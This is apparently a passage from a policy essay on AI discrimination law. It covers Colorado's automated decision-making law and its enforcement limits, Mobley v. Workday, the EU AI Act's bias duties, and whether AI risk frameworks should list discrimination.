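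In comments for the October hearing, businesses asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear shortly before companies had to follow them, and asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general had said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the attorney general. At the same stage, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

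The law may have little force at first, because the April court order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order gives xAI 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and Colorado may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. As worded, this is not limited to violations by xAI. If the state adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and if the court then ruled on 1 March, Colorado could not act on violations up to 15 March. The docket showed no injunction request by 16 November.

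Even after that, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. This requirement expires in 2030 and does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where technology substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's law also covers systems that assist a person. But Californians can generally opt out of an automated decision or appeal to someone with authority to overturn it. One exception covers some hiring and admissions tools, provided they work for their purpose without unlawfully discriminating, so employers that want to use it have a reason to test for discrimination.

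Connecticut's 2026 law encourages testing more directly by letting courts treat a company's efforts to test for bias as a mitigating factor in an employment discrimination case. Texas, by contrast, made discrimination claims under its AI law depend on intent, which would exclude most of the faults found in real systems because nobody intended them.

### Federal enforcement and the Workday case

Colorado is relying on ordinary discrimination law while the federal government is enforcing less of it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases and to eliminate that kind of liability as far as the law allows. In September the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, would close those based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department withdrew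 its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. They no longer have the help of the agency's investigators, which matters more when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

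Workday argued that employment laws did not apply to it because it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed the main claims to continue. She ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. She saw no reason to treat a decision by software differently from one by a person. But she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case continued mainly on disparate impact.

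In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. She reasoned that they all raised the same question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

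Neither ruling found discrimination. At these stages, a court asks whether the allegations would amount to discrimination if true, or whether the applicants are similar enough to proceed together. Mobley would still have to prove that the tools disadvantaged older applicants and that the disparity came from Workday's system rather than from employers' own requirements. Workday denies that its products discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

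Mobley's lawsuit is good evidence that existing law can apply to an AI vendor without an AI statute, but also that this happens slowly. More than two years after he sued, the court had not yet examined whether there was a disparity. Mandatory testing of the software in advance might have answered that question before he applied.

### The European Union's duties on bias

The European Union has kept the kind of preventive duty that Colorado abandoned. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk. Article 10 requires the companies that build them to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

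Developers must also state what they assume the data measure. That requirement could have exposed the fault in the hospital software, because its developers would have had to write down that they were using spending as a measure of illness. Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. A threshold that widens a gap is less clearly a data problem, but the Act's broader duty to manage risks to fundamental rights could cover it.

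Testing for racial bias requires information about race, which European privacy law normally restricts. The EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is nearly the opposite of the US Justice Department's position, which treats attention to demographic results as a step towards discrimination. But the Act sets no required fairness measure or maximum disparity, so it does not require companies to equalise results across groups.

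Public bodies, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role in them.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties to hiring, credit and welfare systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would rely on were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Europe has the more ambitious law, but like Colorado it has struggled to bring a preventive duty into force. Existing European discrimination and privacy law applies in the meantime.

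### Where risk frameworks place discrimination

Frameworks for the most capable general-purpose models mostly treat discrimination as secondary. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, so a company could add it.

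A large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report* for governments. The first edition, in January 2025, gave bias its own section among the risks from malfunctions, next to unreliable products and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, focused on emerging risks at the frontier of AI and had no separate section on bias.

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed only the institute's remit, and British equality law still applies to employers and banks that use AI.

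The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader approach in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, which lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, which can come from institutions and society, from statistical bias in data and methods and from bias caused by the mental habits of the people involved. It asks organisations to manage all three, so a harm inherited from society still counts as a risk of the system. NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI groups harmful bias with homogenisation, the tendency of outputs to become alike.

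That approach has since lost political support. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The framework could still include bias as a category without those references, but removing them may discourage agencies from giving bias much attention.

These lists reflect each body's purpose as well as its view of the danger. A security institute with experts on pathogens and hacking is not well placed to audit a bank, so the absence of lending from its list is weak evidence that its staff think discrimination is unimportant. But it means another body has to audit lenders.

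### Whether to list an inherited harm as an AI risk

Someone who traces disparities to society might object that listing discrimination as an AI risk blames the wrong cause. A list of AI risks should help people decide what to do about AI, and if segregated schools produce the disparity, auditing a model won't improve the schools. The audit may even lead officials to think they have dealt with the problem. Listing discrimination could also discourage useful automation. The pandemic lenders that automated their work served more Black-owned businesses, and a framework that recorded only the software's remaining disparities would have omitted that improvement.

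Another objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to prevent discrimination in its use, because the developer does not know which label a hospital will choose or where a bank will set its threshold. Tests on the model alone would miss disparities caused by those choices, and might fail a model for biases that never affect a decision. This is a reason to put most duties on the companies that use AI for a particular purpose, as the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law partly do.

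An organisation can still be responsible for a harm it did not originate. A water company has to test for lead from old pipes because it delivers the water and can often reduce the contamination. A company that uses a model is in a similar position. The hospital software's makers had not caused unequal access to medical care, but they could change the label. A risk assessment that covered only harms that began inside the software could have missed that correction.

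Changing what the assessment measures can address the objection about useful automation. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, and a framework could make the same kind of comparison part of every deployer's assessment. Assessors would then credit a model for reducing an existing disparity, and deployers could not blame the data if their model made it worse.

No single employer can detect a bias that language models from different companies share, but a developer or public institute could test for one by giving many models the same applicants to assess. So there is a good case for frameworks for general-purpose models to cover at least these shared biases, even if employers, banks and hospitals should do most of the work on discrimination.
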